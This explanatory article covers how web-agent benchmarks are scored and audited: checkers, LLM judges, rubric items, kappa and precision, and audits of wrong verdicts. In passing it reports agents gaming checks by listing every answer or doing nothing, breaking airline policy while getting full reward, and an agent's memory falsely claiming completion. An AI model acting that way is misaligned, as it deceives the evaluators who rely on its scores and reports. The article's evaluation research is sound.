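# Why execution-based checkers and whole-trajectory LLM judges struggle to score long web agent tasks

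## How are web agents scored, and how is a scorer itself tested?

A web agent is a language model that operates a web browser to carry out a request in ordinary language. It opens pages, clicks, types and scrolls until it gives a final answer or runs out of permitted steps. Researchers and companies compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. People can judge an attempt by watching it, but this is slow and expensive, so most benchmarks use a program or a second language model, either of which can be wrong.

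### The agent and its trajectory

One of the tasks classed as easy in *Odysseys*, a benchmark of 200 long web tasks (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), is a request from someone setting up a kitchen. The agent must find a recipe for roasted Brussels sprouts with both Parmesan and balsamic vinegar, and note its title, oven temperature and cooking time. It must then check on the cookware maker Le Creuset's site whether a light green Dutch oven comes in the 5.5-quart size. Finally, it must find a YouTube video on whether a dishwasher needs an air gap (a fitting that stops dirty water from flowing back into the machine), start the video and explain the main decision points. The user wants all three pages left open in separate tabs.

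The agent works through it in a loop. At each step the model receives an observation of the current page and chooses an action; the browser performs the action and returns a new observation. An observation may be a screenshot, the page's underlying code, or an accessibility tree, which is a compact text outline of the page's links, buttons and other elements. He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *WebVoyager*, give the model an input at step t that can be written as

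c_t = (I, h_t, o_t)

where I is the user's instruction, h_t is the history of all earlier observations and actions, and o_t is the current observation. The model maps c_t to the next action, a_t. In practice their agent does not keep all of this. Too many old page views may confuse the model, so it retains only the three most recent ones, together with the whole history of its own thoughts and actions.

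The trajectory is the full record of one run: the screenshots or page text, the agent's actions, its stated reasoning and its final answer. Some agents omit parts of this record. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) found in *An Illusion of Progress?* that OpenAI's agent Operator did not provide its intermediate reasoning and that SeeAct, an early research agent, did not always return a final answer. A trajectory differs from the state of the websites. If an agent orders shoes, the confirmation page is part of the trajectory, but the order is stored in the shop's database. A scorer may have access to only one of the two.

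### Checkers, judges and rubric items

An execution-based checker is a program written for a particular task. It inspects the agent's answer, the address of a page, the page's content or the site's stored data, and returns pass, fail or a score. One task in *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) is to post a question on a forum about whether one needs a car in New York. The checker finds the newest post and tests whether its address belongs to the New York section and its text contains the phrase "a car in NYC". The steps the agent took do not affect the result. A checker for the kitchen request would be much harder to write, because it would have to accept any suitable recipe on any site, read product options from a live shop page, and check whether a free-text explanation of air gaps is correct.

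A whole-trajectory judge is a language model that receives the request and the trajectory and returns one verdict. Xue and colleagues write this as O = Evaluator(T, A, I), where T is the task description, A the sequence of actions, I the sequence of screenshots, and O either success or failure. A direct judge gets a fixed set of evidence in one model call, whereas an agentic judge uses tools to look through the trajectory. Both are attractive because nobody has to write new code for each task.

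A rubric item is one requirement of a task, worded so that a grader can check it separately from the others. In Odysseys, each item states the requirement and describes how to verify it. One item for the kitchen task asks for a recipe page that shows the title, both ingredients, the oven temperature and the cooking time. Another asks for the Le Creuset product page with the answer to the question about size and colour. A rubric judge is a language model that gives a verdict on each item rather than on the whole run. Jang and colleagues had a language model generate the items along with the tasks, then verified every item themselves. The 200 tasks have 1,225 items, between 3 and 12 per task. The paper reports both the average share of items that an agent satisfied and the share of tasks on which it satisfied every item.

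Scorers also differ in what they measure. An outcome score records whether the user's goal was reached, and a process score records how well the agent acted, given what the environment allowed. The two scores can differ if, for example, Le Creuset's site blocks automated visitors, because an agent can then act sensibly and still fail. Jang and colleagues instruct their judge to report failure in such cases. An outcome score can also miss side effects, which are things the agent did that the user did not request and that matter to the user, such as buying the Dutch oven.

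### How the tasks grew longer

*World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) introduced a platform for keyboard-and-mouse agents, and early agents practised on its MiniWoB collection of small synthetic web tasks. WebArena has 812 tasks, each with an evaluation method, on full-size websites that researchers host themselves: a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service and a content management system. Self-hosting lets researchers reset every site to a known state and query its data, but it limits them to the few sites they can rebuild. WebVoyager has 643 tasks on 15 popular live sites. Prices and schedules change there, and only 22.3% of the tasks had a stable, complete list of correct answers, so He and colleagues tried GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, as an automatic judge alongside human graders. Xue and colleagues then showed that a simple agent relying on Google Search could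 solve 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. They built a harder successor, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites and its own language-model judge.

Most of these tasks were still short, but two benchmarks from 2026 introduced longer ones. Odysseys combines several errands across different live sites into one request, with instructions that average 272 words. *OSWorld 2.0* covers desktop and web work such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts and emails. Its median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, roughly 48 times as long as the median in the original OSWorld. Recent run lengths for Online-Mind2Web come from *Webwright*, a paper by Lu, Xu and colleagues on an agent that controls the browser by writing code.

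| Benchmark | Human effort per task | Length of agent runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 110 seconds on average | – | Zhou and colleagues |
| WebVoyager | – | at most 15 steps | He and colleagues |
| OSWorld | median of about 2 minutes | about 30 steps on average | *OSWorld 2.0* |
| Online-Mind2Web | up to 5 steps (easy), 11 or more (hard) | averages of 21.9 and 26.3 steps with two models | Xue and colleagues; Lu and colleagues |
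| Odysseys | – | averages of 64.4 to 81.3 steps for the leading agents, under a cap of 100 | Jang and colleagues |
| OSWorld 2.0 | median of about 1.6 hours | average of 318 tool calls with Claude Opus 4.7 | *OSWorld 2.0* |

These figures are only roughly comparable because agents do different amounts in a single step. On Odysseys, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 issued 2.03 actions per step on average while Anthropic's Opus 4.6 issued exactly one, so GPT-5.4's 64.4 steps contain about 130 actions. An agent that writes code, like the one Lu and colleagues built, can fill in an entire form in one step. A complete run of a long task is also often longer than the averages suggest, because step limits cut some runs short. Opus 4.6 reached the 100-step limit on 39% of Odysseys tasks, and when Jang and colleagues doubled the limit, the share of tasks it completed in full rose from 44.5% to 76.5%.

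Longer tasks give a judge more evidence to review. If each step produces one screenshot, a typical Opus 4.6 run on Odysseys produces about 80, while a WebVoyager run produced at most 15.

### The claim about long tasks

Jang and colleagues argue that neither of the usual scoring methods suits the long tasks in Odysseys (section 3.3). Execution-based verification needs a handcrafted scoring rule for each task, while language-model judges turn an entire trajectory into a score or a pass/fail verdict. They consider both unsuitable because of the tasks' long-term nature and "the difficulty of crafting rules-based rewards for each task". In the introduction, they add that a judge's single pass-or-fail grade "becomes increasingly unreliable as tasks grow more complex and action sequences lengthen".

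In their review of earlier benchmarks, Jang and colleagues describe execution-based verification as precise but difficult to scale. A benchmark of long tasks with programmed checks would be evidence against that difficulty, and OSWorld 2.0 looks like one, since it scores hour-long tasks mostly by programmed checks of the final state. But its builders host 31 websites themselves and can inspect the data behind them. Odysseys runs on the live internet, where benchmark builders have no access to a shop's or an airline's records. How hard it is to check a task therefore depends on who controls the site as well as on how long the task is.

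The claim about judges is that their errors increase with task length and complexity, which can only be tested by comparing their verdicts with human ones. The most direct test would compare the same judge's error rates on short and long runs, since a judge that does badly on long runs might do just as badly on short ones. Jang and colleagues instead report that, on 120 runs by Opus 4.6, item-by-item verdicts matched human labels better than single verdicts did. This supports item-by-item judging more directly than it supports the claim that errors increase with length and complexity. *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) nonetheless cites Odysseys as having identified the inadequacy of whole-trajectory judging for long tasks.

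Checkers can be unreliable too. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, describe a benchmark score as the output of a pipeline that can fail at several points. The task may be out of date, the trajectory may lack the decisive screenshot, or the scorer may reject a valid solution that its author did not foresee. On this view, every scorer is a measuring instrument that needs to be tested before anyone relies on its results.

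### Testing a scorer against human labels

To test either a checker or a judge, researchers collect a sample of runs, have people mark each one as a success or a failure, and compare the scorer's verdicts with these human reference labels. Xue and colleagues had at least two annotators label every run, with a third to resolve conflicts. Dong and colleagues used two groups of people who worked independently, without seeing each other's labels or those of the language models in the same study.

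Suppose, as an invented example, that a judge scores 100 runs, of which people consider 40 successful.

| | People: success | People: failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 35 true positives | 15 false positives | 50 |
| Judge: failure | 5 false negatives | 45 true negatives | 50 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

A false positive is a failed run that the judge scored as a success, and a false negative is a successful run that it scored as a failure. The common measures are all calculated from the counts of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives.

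| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of accepted runs that truly succeeded | 35 / 50 | 0.70 |
| Recall | share of true successes that the judge accepted | 35 / 40 | 0.875 |
| False positive rate | share of true failures that the judge accepted | 15 / 60 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy, or agreement | share of all runs with matching verdicts | (35 + 45) / 100 | 0.80 |
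| Balanced accuracy | mean of the accuracy on true successes and on true failures | (0.875 + 0.75) / 2 | 0.81 |
| Cohen's kappa | agreement beyond what chance would produce | see below | 0.60 |

Some papers also give F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 0.78 here.

Kappa corrects for the fact that two raters who ignored the runs and guessed would still agree fairly often. In the example the judge accepts 50% of the runs and people accept 40%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would accept a run 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 of the time, and both would reject it 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30 of the time. Chance alone would thus produce agreement of 0.50. The observed agreement is 0.80, so

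κ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

The judge's kappa is 0.60, which means its agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect. By comparison, He and colleagues measured 85.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.70 for GPT-4V when it received all the screenshots of a run.

Benchmarks usually publish a success rate, in which false positives and false negatives partly cancel. The invented judge makes 20 mistakes, but its success rate is 50% where people would report 40%, a gap of ten points. In *StructAgent* (2026), the judge agreed with human labels on 129 of 150 runs, and its 7 false positives and 14 false negatives lowered the success rate by only 4.7 points. A small gap is good evidence that an agent's average is about right, but much weaker evidence that the verdict on any particular run is correct. *StructAgent* also lists false positives as 4.7%, but that is a share of all 150 runs. The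 false positive rate in the table above divides by the number of true failures, so it is always at least as high (25% against 15% in the invented example).

The choice of runs limits which scoring errors a test can find. Dong and colleagues examined only runs that benchmarks had already scored as failures, and they point out that such a sample can reveal false negatives but not false positives. In the invented example, this would mean checking only the judge's 50 rejections, which would reveal the 5 wrong ones but miss the 15 runs it wrongly accepted.

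Precision and kappa also depend on how often the agent succeeds. If the same judge, with a recall of 0.875 and a false positive rate of 0.25, scores 100 runs of which only 8 truly succeeded, it accepts 7 of the 8 successes and 23 of the 92 failures. Its balanced accuracy is still 0.81, but its precision falls to 7/30, or 0.23, and its kappa to 0.28. Success rates that low do occur. On the hard tasks in Odysseys, under the 100-step cap, Opus 4.6 fully completed 11.0% and GPT-5.4 completed 3.7%. A judge can therefore look worse on long tasks just because agents fail them more often, even if it judges long trajectories as well as short ones. The effect should shrink as agents improve, and they are improving quickly. The best agent in the OSWorld 2.0 paper fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. By early December 2026, the top entry on the leaderboard at Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, Claude Opus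 5, had reached 44.33%.

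## How does an execution-based checker decide, and when is it wrong?

An execution-based checker gives a wrong verdict when the evidence it inspects omits something that matters to the user, or when the condition the task's author wrote in advance does not match the request.

### What checkers inspect

Researchers have widely adopted the checks that WebArena introduced. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a benchmark of tedious web chores, reuses the following set.

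| Check | Evidence | The run passes if |
|---|---|---|
| exact_match | the agent's answer | the answer is identical to the reference answer |
| must_include | the agent's answer | the reference text appears anywhere in the answer |
| fuzzy_match | the agent's answer | a language model considers the answer equivalent in meaning to the reference |
| url_match | the address of the last page | the address matches the reference address |
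| program_html | chosen elements of a page after the run | their content matches the expected content |

WebArena groups exact_match, must_include and fuzzy_match under the name string_match because all three check the agent's text answer. The forum task in the previous section uses program_html. A task can also combine checks, such as requiring both a correct answer and a changed page. Because fuzzy_match calls a language model, some of WebArena's verdicts do not come from fixed rules.

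Among the fixed rules for checking answers, the lenient must_include is far more common than exact_match. *Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025), a report on an agent from H Company, counts 176 WebArena tasks that use must_include and 45 that use exact_match.

OSWorld's tasks run on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers can inspect and reset. When the agent stops, a task-specific function (a "getter") reads the relevant file, setting or application state from the machine, and a "metric" compares it with the expected result. WorkArena's tasks take place in ServiceNow, a platform companies use for IT requests and similar paperwork. The benchmark's checkers look up the relevant records and compare their fields with the required values.

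None of these checks depends on the agent's route. An agent can reach a page through a menu, a search box or a typed address and still pass. This suits web tasks, which usually allow many routes. But whoever writes the check must foresee every acceptable result and describe it in a form that a program can test.

### One checker and two wrong verdicts

Consider an invented task for an agent in a shop's order system: "Change the delivery address of order 187 to 12 Hill Street, and tell me the order total." The correct total is $84. A simple checker could look like this:

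```
function check(answer, database):
    order = database.find_order(187)
    if order.delivery_address does not contain "12 Hill Street":
        return FAIL
    if answer does not contain "$84":
        return FAIL
    return PASS
```

Suppose the agent changes the address and replies, "The total is 84 dollars." The user has everything they asked for, but the reply does not contain the characters "$84", so the checker returns a false negative.

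Suppose the agent changes the address but misreads the total and replies, "The total is $840." The characters "$84" appear inside "$840", so the checker passes the run, which is a false positive. It would also pass a run that changed the address on every one of the customer's orders, because it reads only order 187.

Converting the answer to a number before comparing it would fix both errors in the total. To catch the changes to other orders, the checker would have to compare the whole order table before and after the run and allow only the change the user requested. If the shop's address form shortens "Street" to "St", the checker needs another rule for that.

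Real benchmarks contain errors like these. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that WebArena's substring matching checks only whether an answer contains the expected text, so an agent can pass even if it adds irrelevant information. In τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks, agents could pass by listing every possible answer, and the paper estimates that this flaw overstated performance by 40%.

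Other checkers reject results that their authors did not foresee. XLANG, the research group that maintains OSWorld, gives the example of a task that asks the agent to join two CSV files (plain-text tables). The instruction does not specify what to do with the second file's header row, so a fair checker has to accept every reasonable way of joining them. Another task, changing the background of the code editor VS Code, had been marked infeasible because the built-in options did not allow it, but an agent could do it with an extension. Similarly, Andreux and colleagues found that their agent switched Chrome's interface to Korean by running system commands in a terminal, although OSWorld's annotators had labelled the task impossible.

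The stored answer can be wrong too. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) audited benchmarks for agents that call software tools directly. In one task, a user cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 and reported $708. The checker required the text "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights, and failed the run even though the database and all five tool actions were correct.

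A checker can also stop working when the website it reads changes. Some of OSWorld's Chrome tasks use live websites, and their checkers find information there with selectors, which are rules for locating an element in a page's code. When the sites changed, the selectors broke. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, this lowered the agent UI-TARS's measured success rate on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

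### An audit of 150 failed runs

Dong and colleagues measured how often runs recorded as failures had actually succeeded. They took 150 runs that the benchmarks had scored as failures, 93 of them web runs from the public collection of *AgentRewardBench* (2025) and 57 of them desktop runs from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected release of OSWorld. *AgentRewardBench* warns that rule-based checks may not always recognise successful runs.

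Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model, independently reviewed each run's reasoning, actions and screenshots, and labelled the run a genuine failure, a checker error, a broken task or unclear. A checker error means the agent satisfied the task but the checker rejected the run. A broken task is one that no agent could have completed as released, for instance because the reference was out of date or the environment blocked it. The two groups of human reviewers then labelled 104 runs: all 74 on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and 30 on which they agreed. For the other 46 runs, the final label is the models' shared verdict.

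| Benchmark | Evidence the checker uses | Runs | Genuine failures | Checker errors | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | final state of the machine and applications | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | answer, address and page content | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | as WebArena, plus images | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
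| WorkArena | ServiceNow records and fields | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.0% |
| AssistantBench | answer to a question about the open web | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

Overall, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. Checker errors accounted for 10.7% of all failure verdicts and broken tasks for 4.7%.

The causes differed between benchmarks. WebArena's five errors came from answer matching. In one, the checker rejected an agent's correct list of the five posts, out of the top ten in a books forum, that recommended a single book. OSWorld's eight errors came from valid solutions that its state checks did not cover. One of its broken tasks was about the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data. AssistantBench's checkers made no detected errors, but five of its runs met obstacles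 on the live web. In one, an agent looking for a place to eat got an error from DuckDuckGo and then a CAPTCHA from Google.

Whether those five AssistantBench verdicts are wrong depends on what the score should measure. The agents did not get an answer, so zero is accurate as an outcome score. If those five verdicts count as correct, the number of wrong verdicts falls from 23 to 18 out of 150, or 12%.

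WorkArena's result of 0 errors in 24 verdicts fits the idea that database records are easier to check than free text. A request to fill in a form with given values leaves little room for unexpected but valid results. But the sample is too small to establish this. The method Dong and colleagues use for their overall figure gives a true error rate between 0% and about 14% for WorkArena, and between about 10% and 42% for WebArena, which had 5 errors in 23 verdicts. Dong and colleagues warn against treating the figures for single benchmarks as calibrated estimates.

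The overall error rate also depends on who reviews the runs. On the 104 runs that all the reviewers labelled, one group of people considered 20.2% of the verdicts wrong and the other group 13.5%. GPT-5.5 labelled 13.5% wrong and Claude 7.7%. These runs are harder than average because they include every run on which the models disagreed.

Dong and colleagues also had the two models review the runs again without screenshots. GPT-5.5 changed 12 of its verdicts and Claude changed 13. GPT-5.5 detected 8 checker errors, down from 14, and Claude detected 6, down from 10. Agreement between the models, measured by kappa, dropped from 0.71 to 0.60. An audit based only on text logs would have missed around 40% of the errors the same models found with images, and would have made the checkers look more accurate than they were.

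The 15.3% figure is a share of failure verdicts, not the false negative rate, which is the share of successful runs that a checker rejects. Calculating that rate also requires the number of runs that the checker correctly passed, but the audit sampled only failures.

### The WebArena-Lite audit

Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, come closer to measuring the false negative rate because they scored complete sets of runs. WebArena-Lite is a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. They ran GPT-5.5 on all of them in four settings, applied the original checkers, and had people review every run that the checkers marked as failed. In every setting, the agent had a memory system that recorded verified facts and remaining steps. In two settings, it also received a written guide to the usual procedure for the task, without the answer. The agent was limited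 to 15 or 25 steps, depending on the setting.

| Support for the agent | Step limit | Passed by the checker | Successful after review | Points recovered | Share of successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 15 | 49 (29.70%) | 58 (35.15%) | 5.45 | 15.5% |
| Memory and guide | 15 | 49 (29.70%) | 61 (36.97%) | 7.27 | 19.7% |
| Memory | 25 | 43 (26.06%) | 57 (34.55%) | 8.49 | 24.6% |
| Memory and guide | 25 | 51 (30.91%) | 63 (38.18%) | 7.27 | 19.0% |

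The review recovered 47 successes, which raised the success rate by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points, depending on the setting. The checkers had missed about one in six to one in four of the successful runs. The true share missed would be higher if some of the runs they passed were failures, because Gan and colleagues count all of those runs as successes.

The 47 recovered runs mean that 10% of the checkers' 468 failure verdicts were wrong. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, the share for WebArena was 21.7% (5 of 23). The samples differ in tasks and agents, and the audit's count is too uncertain for the gap to mean much.

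The checker mostly erred by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format, successful changes to a site that its final rule did not detect, and valid results followed by an incompatible stop or answer action. Reviewers could change a verdict only under written rules. They accepted equivalent formats, harmless extra text, and a different order when the user had not specified one. They did not accept half-completed forms, answers without support on a page, or the agent's own statement that it had finished. The last rule mattered because the agent's memory recorded 100% completion in seven failed runs in the strongest setting.

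Two of the cases show how the reviewers treated failures differently. One task asks for the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. The agent found a time of about three hours and 24 minutes by its fourth step, but then produced several invalid final actions, and the system recorded an execution error even after the agent exited correctly. Gan and colleagues describe this as a conflict between successful browsing and the rules for stopping. In the other task, the agent entered the right dates for a sales report but never ran the report, and the reviewers kept that failure.

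A checker is justified in rejecting an answer for its format when the instruction states that format, since following it is then part of the task. The rejection is harder to justify when the instruction is an ordinary question and the format appears only in the checker's code.

Missed successes also changed the apparent effect of a longer run. With memory alone, raising the limit from 15 to 25 steps reduced the number of passes from 49 to 43. After review, the numbers were 58 and 57, so most of the decline came from checker errors. A longer run gives an agent more chances to leave a correct page or add an invalid action after it has finished. But these results only weakly suggest that checkers do worse on longer runs. With the guide, the checkers missed 12 successes at either limit. Gan and colleagues ran each task once per setting and advise against comparing the two limits directly. Even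 25 steps is short by the standards of Odysseys.

### Repaired checkers

Careful repair should remove errors caused by formatting and outdated answers. In *WebArena Verified*, El hattami, Thakkar and colleagues (2025) audited all 812 WebArena tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected checks that did not match them. They replaced substring matching with comparisons that account for data types, and they verify the stored data for tasks that change a site. This reduced false negatives by about 11% on one baseline agent. They also selected a subset of 137 difficult tasks, which cuts the cost of an evaluation by 83%. The subset has 258 tasks in the current release.

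According to the documentation for ServiceNow's released *WebArena-Verified* software, the agent must return its answer in a fixed structure with separate fields for the kind of task, the status and the data, so the checker no longer has to search for a value inside a paragraph of text. In one task, the agent must report the number of successful orders in each month from January to May 2023. If it writes "Jan", "Feb" and "March", the checker converts all of them to full lower-case names before comparing them with the reference.

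To check navigation and changes to a site, the checker reads a log of the browser's requests to the server, which records each request's address and type and the server's response. It does not rely on selectors, so a redesigned page is less likely to break it. Researchers can also save the log and rescore the run later without restarting the websites.

The new structure also removes some false positives. In ServiceNow's example, an agent has to retrieve data but only navigates to the page where the data appears. The original WebArena check passed such a run because it looked only at the page reached. The repaired check fails it because the agent reports the wrong kind of task and returns no data.

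Andreux and colleagues repaired WebArena differently, replacing exact and keyword matching with the majority verdict of five GPT-4.1 calls that each judge the agent's final output. This should pass an answer with a trivial difference in wording and reject one that merely contains the right text. They also corrected 71 tasks, about 9% of the benchmark. Some corrections only fixed spelling, but others changed the verdict. In one task, the reference answer was 24 orders when the correct number was 21. That error causes a false negative when an agent answers 21 and a false positive when it answers 24.

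Their agent scored 69.6% with the corrected tasks and 67.4% without them. Both scores use the five judges, so the 2.2-point difference comes from the corrections. The company that built the agent also chose the corrections, which is a reason to prefer an independent audit, but publishing both scores lets readers see how much the corrections contributed.

Voting helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. If five judges were each independently wrong 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong about 0.9% of the time. But five calls to the same model will often repeat the same mistake, and if they always did, the error rate would stay at 10%. Andreux and colleagues put the error rate of evaluation by language models in general at 5% to 10%.

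### Does repair answer the objection?

Jang and colleagues objected that writing a scoring rule for each task is too difficult when the tasks are long. The repairs partly support that objection, because they show how much manual review even short tasks need. El Hattami and colleagues had to inspect 812 tasks, even though researchers control the sites and a person can complete most of the tasks in a couple of minutes.

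Repairing checkers makes them more accurate, but they still make errors. The OSWorld runs in the audit by Dong and colleagues came from OSWorld-Verified, which already included corrections for alternative solutions, but eight of the 57 failure verdicts were checker errors. A checker's author can add the valid results that earlier agents have found, but later agents may find others.

WebArena Verified's repaired checker accepts more forms of answer than WebArena's original, but it can accept fewer ways of completing a task because some of its checks look for browser requests. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) tests Baya, an agent that can act through a site's programming interface (API) instead of clicking through its pages, and reports that not all of those checks could score it. The paper therefore keeps the revised instructions but uses WebArena's original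 outcome checks for many tasks. It also leaves out all 31 tasks that involve more than one site, which are the closest that WebArena comes to the errands in Odysseys.

The websites must also remain available. *Web$hell* (2026), a paper on a different interface for web agents, reports results on 789 of the 812 repaired tasks because its authors could not download the copy of Wikipedia that the other 23 require.

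Longer tasks have a further disadvantage that follows from arithmetic. Suppose a task has k requirements, each with its own programmed condition, and each condition wrongly rejects a satisfied requirement with probability e. If the errors are independent, the chance that the checker rejects a completely successful run is

1 − (1 − e)^k.

With e = 2%, this is 2% for one requirement, 11% for six and 22% for twelve. Six is about the average number of rubric items in an Odysseys task, and twelve is the maximum. Conditions that seem accurate enough for a short task can therefore produce many false negatives when a task combines several of them. With partial credit, one wrong condition removes only part of the score. No audit described here tests this prediction on long tasks. The audits with web or desktop runs use WebArena, OSWorld and other benchmarks of mostly short tasks.

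### When the end state hides what happened

The audits of failed runs leave out the opposite error. An end-state check can pass a run in which the agent broke a constraint on the way, and the reason is visible in what the checker receives. Its verdict can be written as

V = g(φ(s_T), y)

where s_T is the state of the sites when the agent stops, φ selects the part of that state that the checker reads, y is the agent's answer, and g is the rule that returns pass or fail. Two runs with the same φ(s_T) and the same y must get the same verdict, even if one of them did something that the user had forbidden.

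Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three hotels and book the cheapest refundable room, without contacting any hotel directly. If the agent messages a hotel, the site may store the message somewhere the checker does not read. If the agent books the wrong room first and then cancels it, the final list of active bookings may look correct, although the user may have paid a fee. If it compares only two hotels but happens to book the right room, the site's data may not show the omission. The trajectory would show all three mistakes.

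A checker can also compare the data before and after a run, which can reveal unwanted changes that remain at the end, or use a request log like the one in WebArena Verified, which can reveal a booking that the agent later cancelled. In both cases, the author still has to write a condition for the event. These conditions are harder to write for long tasks, which have more actions, often more constraints, and more opportunities for the agent to make a mistake and undo it.

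*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) documents such runs in airline customer-service tasks. A language-model judge flagged 32 runs by GPT-5 that had received the full reward, and the authors confirmed that 30 of them had broken a rule or procedure. In some, the agent offered compensation that airline policy did not permit. In others, it misstated the cancellation rules or what the insurance covered. This is good evidence that the problem exists. However, the 30 of 32 figure measures the precision of the judge's flags, not the share of all passed runs that were faulty, and the judge may have missed others.

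An agent can also pass by doing nothing, because some τ-bench tasks define success as an unchanged database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* estimates that trivial end states and substring checks together overstated performance by 38%. Vaghasiya and colleagues found a similar case in τ-bench's successor, τ²-Bench. A customer asked to return two orders, but the agent transferred the customer to a human without calling the return tool. The run passed because the expected database was unchanged and no other condition required the return.

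### How common are false positives?

Three sets of results give counts for false positives, although none of them comes from WebArena or OSWorld.

Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 112 tasks from the retail part of τ²-Bench, including both passes and failures. The benchmark's checker had made 11 errors, eight false negatives and three false positives. They also built their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, which first tests the recorded state and uses a language model only for qualities that a program cannot test. A run that fails a required state test cannot pass. In 420 runs, with six models on 70 tasks, the Tool-Veritas checker made 19 false negatives and no false positives. The experts considered only 55 of those runs failures, so the result is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 7%. The researchers designed Tool-Veritas after studying the errors of other benchmarks,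 so its results are more likely to show what a careful checker can achieve than how existing checkers perform.

*AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested checkers written by language models. Each checker receives the task instruction and can read the data before and after a run. The tasks use copies of four workplace services, including the messaging service Slack and the project tracker Linear. The researchers wrote valid and faulty end results for each task, then changed the starting data so that the same instruction required a different result, to test whether the unchanged checker would still judge results correctly.

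In one task, an agent must assign an item called Plot B3 to Rashida without changing the item's status. The model wrote one checker when the status was "Active", and that checker required the status to be "Active". When the item later started as "Dormant", the checker rejected runs that correctly kept that status and accepted a run that wrongly changed it to "Active". A second checker by the same model read the initial status from the data and made no errors. In a task about collecting files, a checker found only eight of the nine qualifying files, so it accepted a result that left out the ninth.

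On the changed data, programs written by the smaller model, DeepSeek Flash, accepted 2.1% of the faulty results and failed to accept 10.4% of the valid ones. For programs written by DeepSeek Pro, the rates were 3.7% and 11.5%. A harder test used results from repeating actions that were correct for the old data but wrong for the new data. Flash's programs accepted 6 of these 96 results, and Pro's accepted 5. When the same models judged the results afresh through the services' interfaces instead of writing a program, they accepted more of the valid results, but Flash also accepted 5.2% of the faulty ones and Pro accepted 2.1%.

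These are genuine false positive rates, but Ning and colleagues constructed the faults themselves, and their reference labels also come from programs. A separate review by GPT-6 Astra agreed with 191 of the 192 labels on which it reached a verdict. The test covers wrong values and missing files well, but neither the checker nor the reference program would catch an agent that broke a constraint without leaving a trace in the data.

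In most of these counts, false negatives outnumber false positives or are proportionally more common. This is consistent with strict conditions, because a faulty run must satisfy every condition to pass, while missing one is enough to fail a valid run. DeepSeek Flash was an exception in two tests. When it judged results afresh, it accepted every valid result but also 5.2% of the faulty ones. In the test with repeated actions, its programs failed to accept 4 of the 96 results that were correct for the old data, but accepted 6 of the 96 that were wrong for the new data. WebArena's heavy use of must_include could also shift the balance, because substring matching is lenient. Measuring that would require people to review the runs that WebArena's checkers passed, which Dong and colleagues list as future work.

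## What does it cost to write checks for each task, and can it be done for tasks that take hours?

Researchers can write programmed checks for tasks that take hours, and OSWorld 2.0 includes them for 108 such tasks. The work required depends largely on who controls the websites.

### The labour of writing checks

Ten annotators spent more than 300 hours creating and refining the 532 tasks in *WebChoreArena*. That is about 34 minutes per task, or about 2.6 hours for each of the 117 templates that they filled with different values to make the tasks. The total includes inventing tasks, running trials with agents and cross-checking, as well as writing the checks. It does not include building websites or designing types of check, because the annotators reused both from WebArena.

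Starting without them takes more work. *CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that writing one computer task by hand, with its starting environment and scoring code, takes hours of expert effort. Each new application adds work because it needs its own setup procedure and its own way of inspecting results. The paper uses this estimate to motivate an automatic method and does not present it as a measurement, but it is close to the WebChoreArena figure per template.

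Checks still need work after a benchmark is released. *WebChoreArena* cites earlier findings that about 20% of WebArena's tasks, or roughly 160 of 812, have ambiguous instructions or annotation errors. One task is to buy the highest-rated product under $20 in a category. The stored answer is that the site cannot sort by rating and the category has too many products, so the checker failed an agent that bought a product with a 100% rating. The code worked as written, and only a person comparing the request, the stored answer and the site would notice the fault. Such faults had little effect on scores when agents failed most tasks, but they matter more as agents improve.

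### Why some requirements cost more than others

A program can check a requirement only if meeting it leaves a trace that the program can read, and these traces vary between applications. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of 1,000 desktop tasks. Its checkers read web pages through the browser's debugging interface, application settings from databases, and documents from the office program or the saved file. These sources can reveal errors that are hard to see on screen, such as two words typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells.

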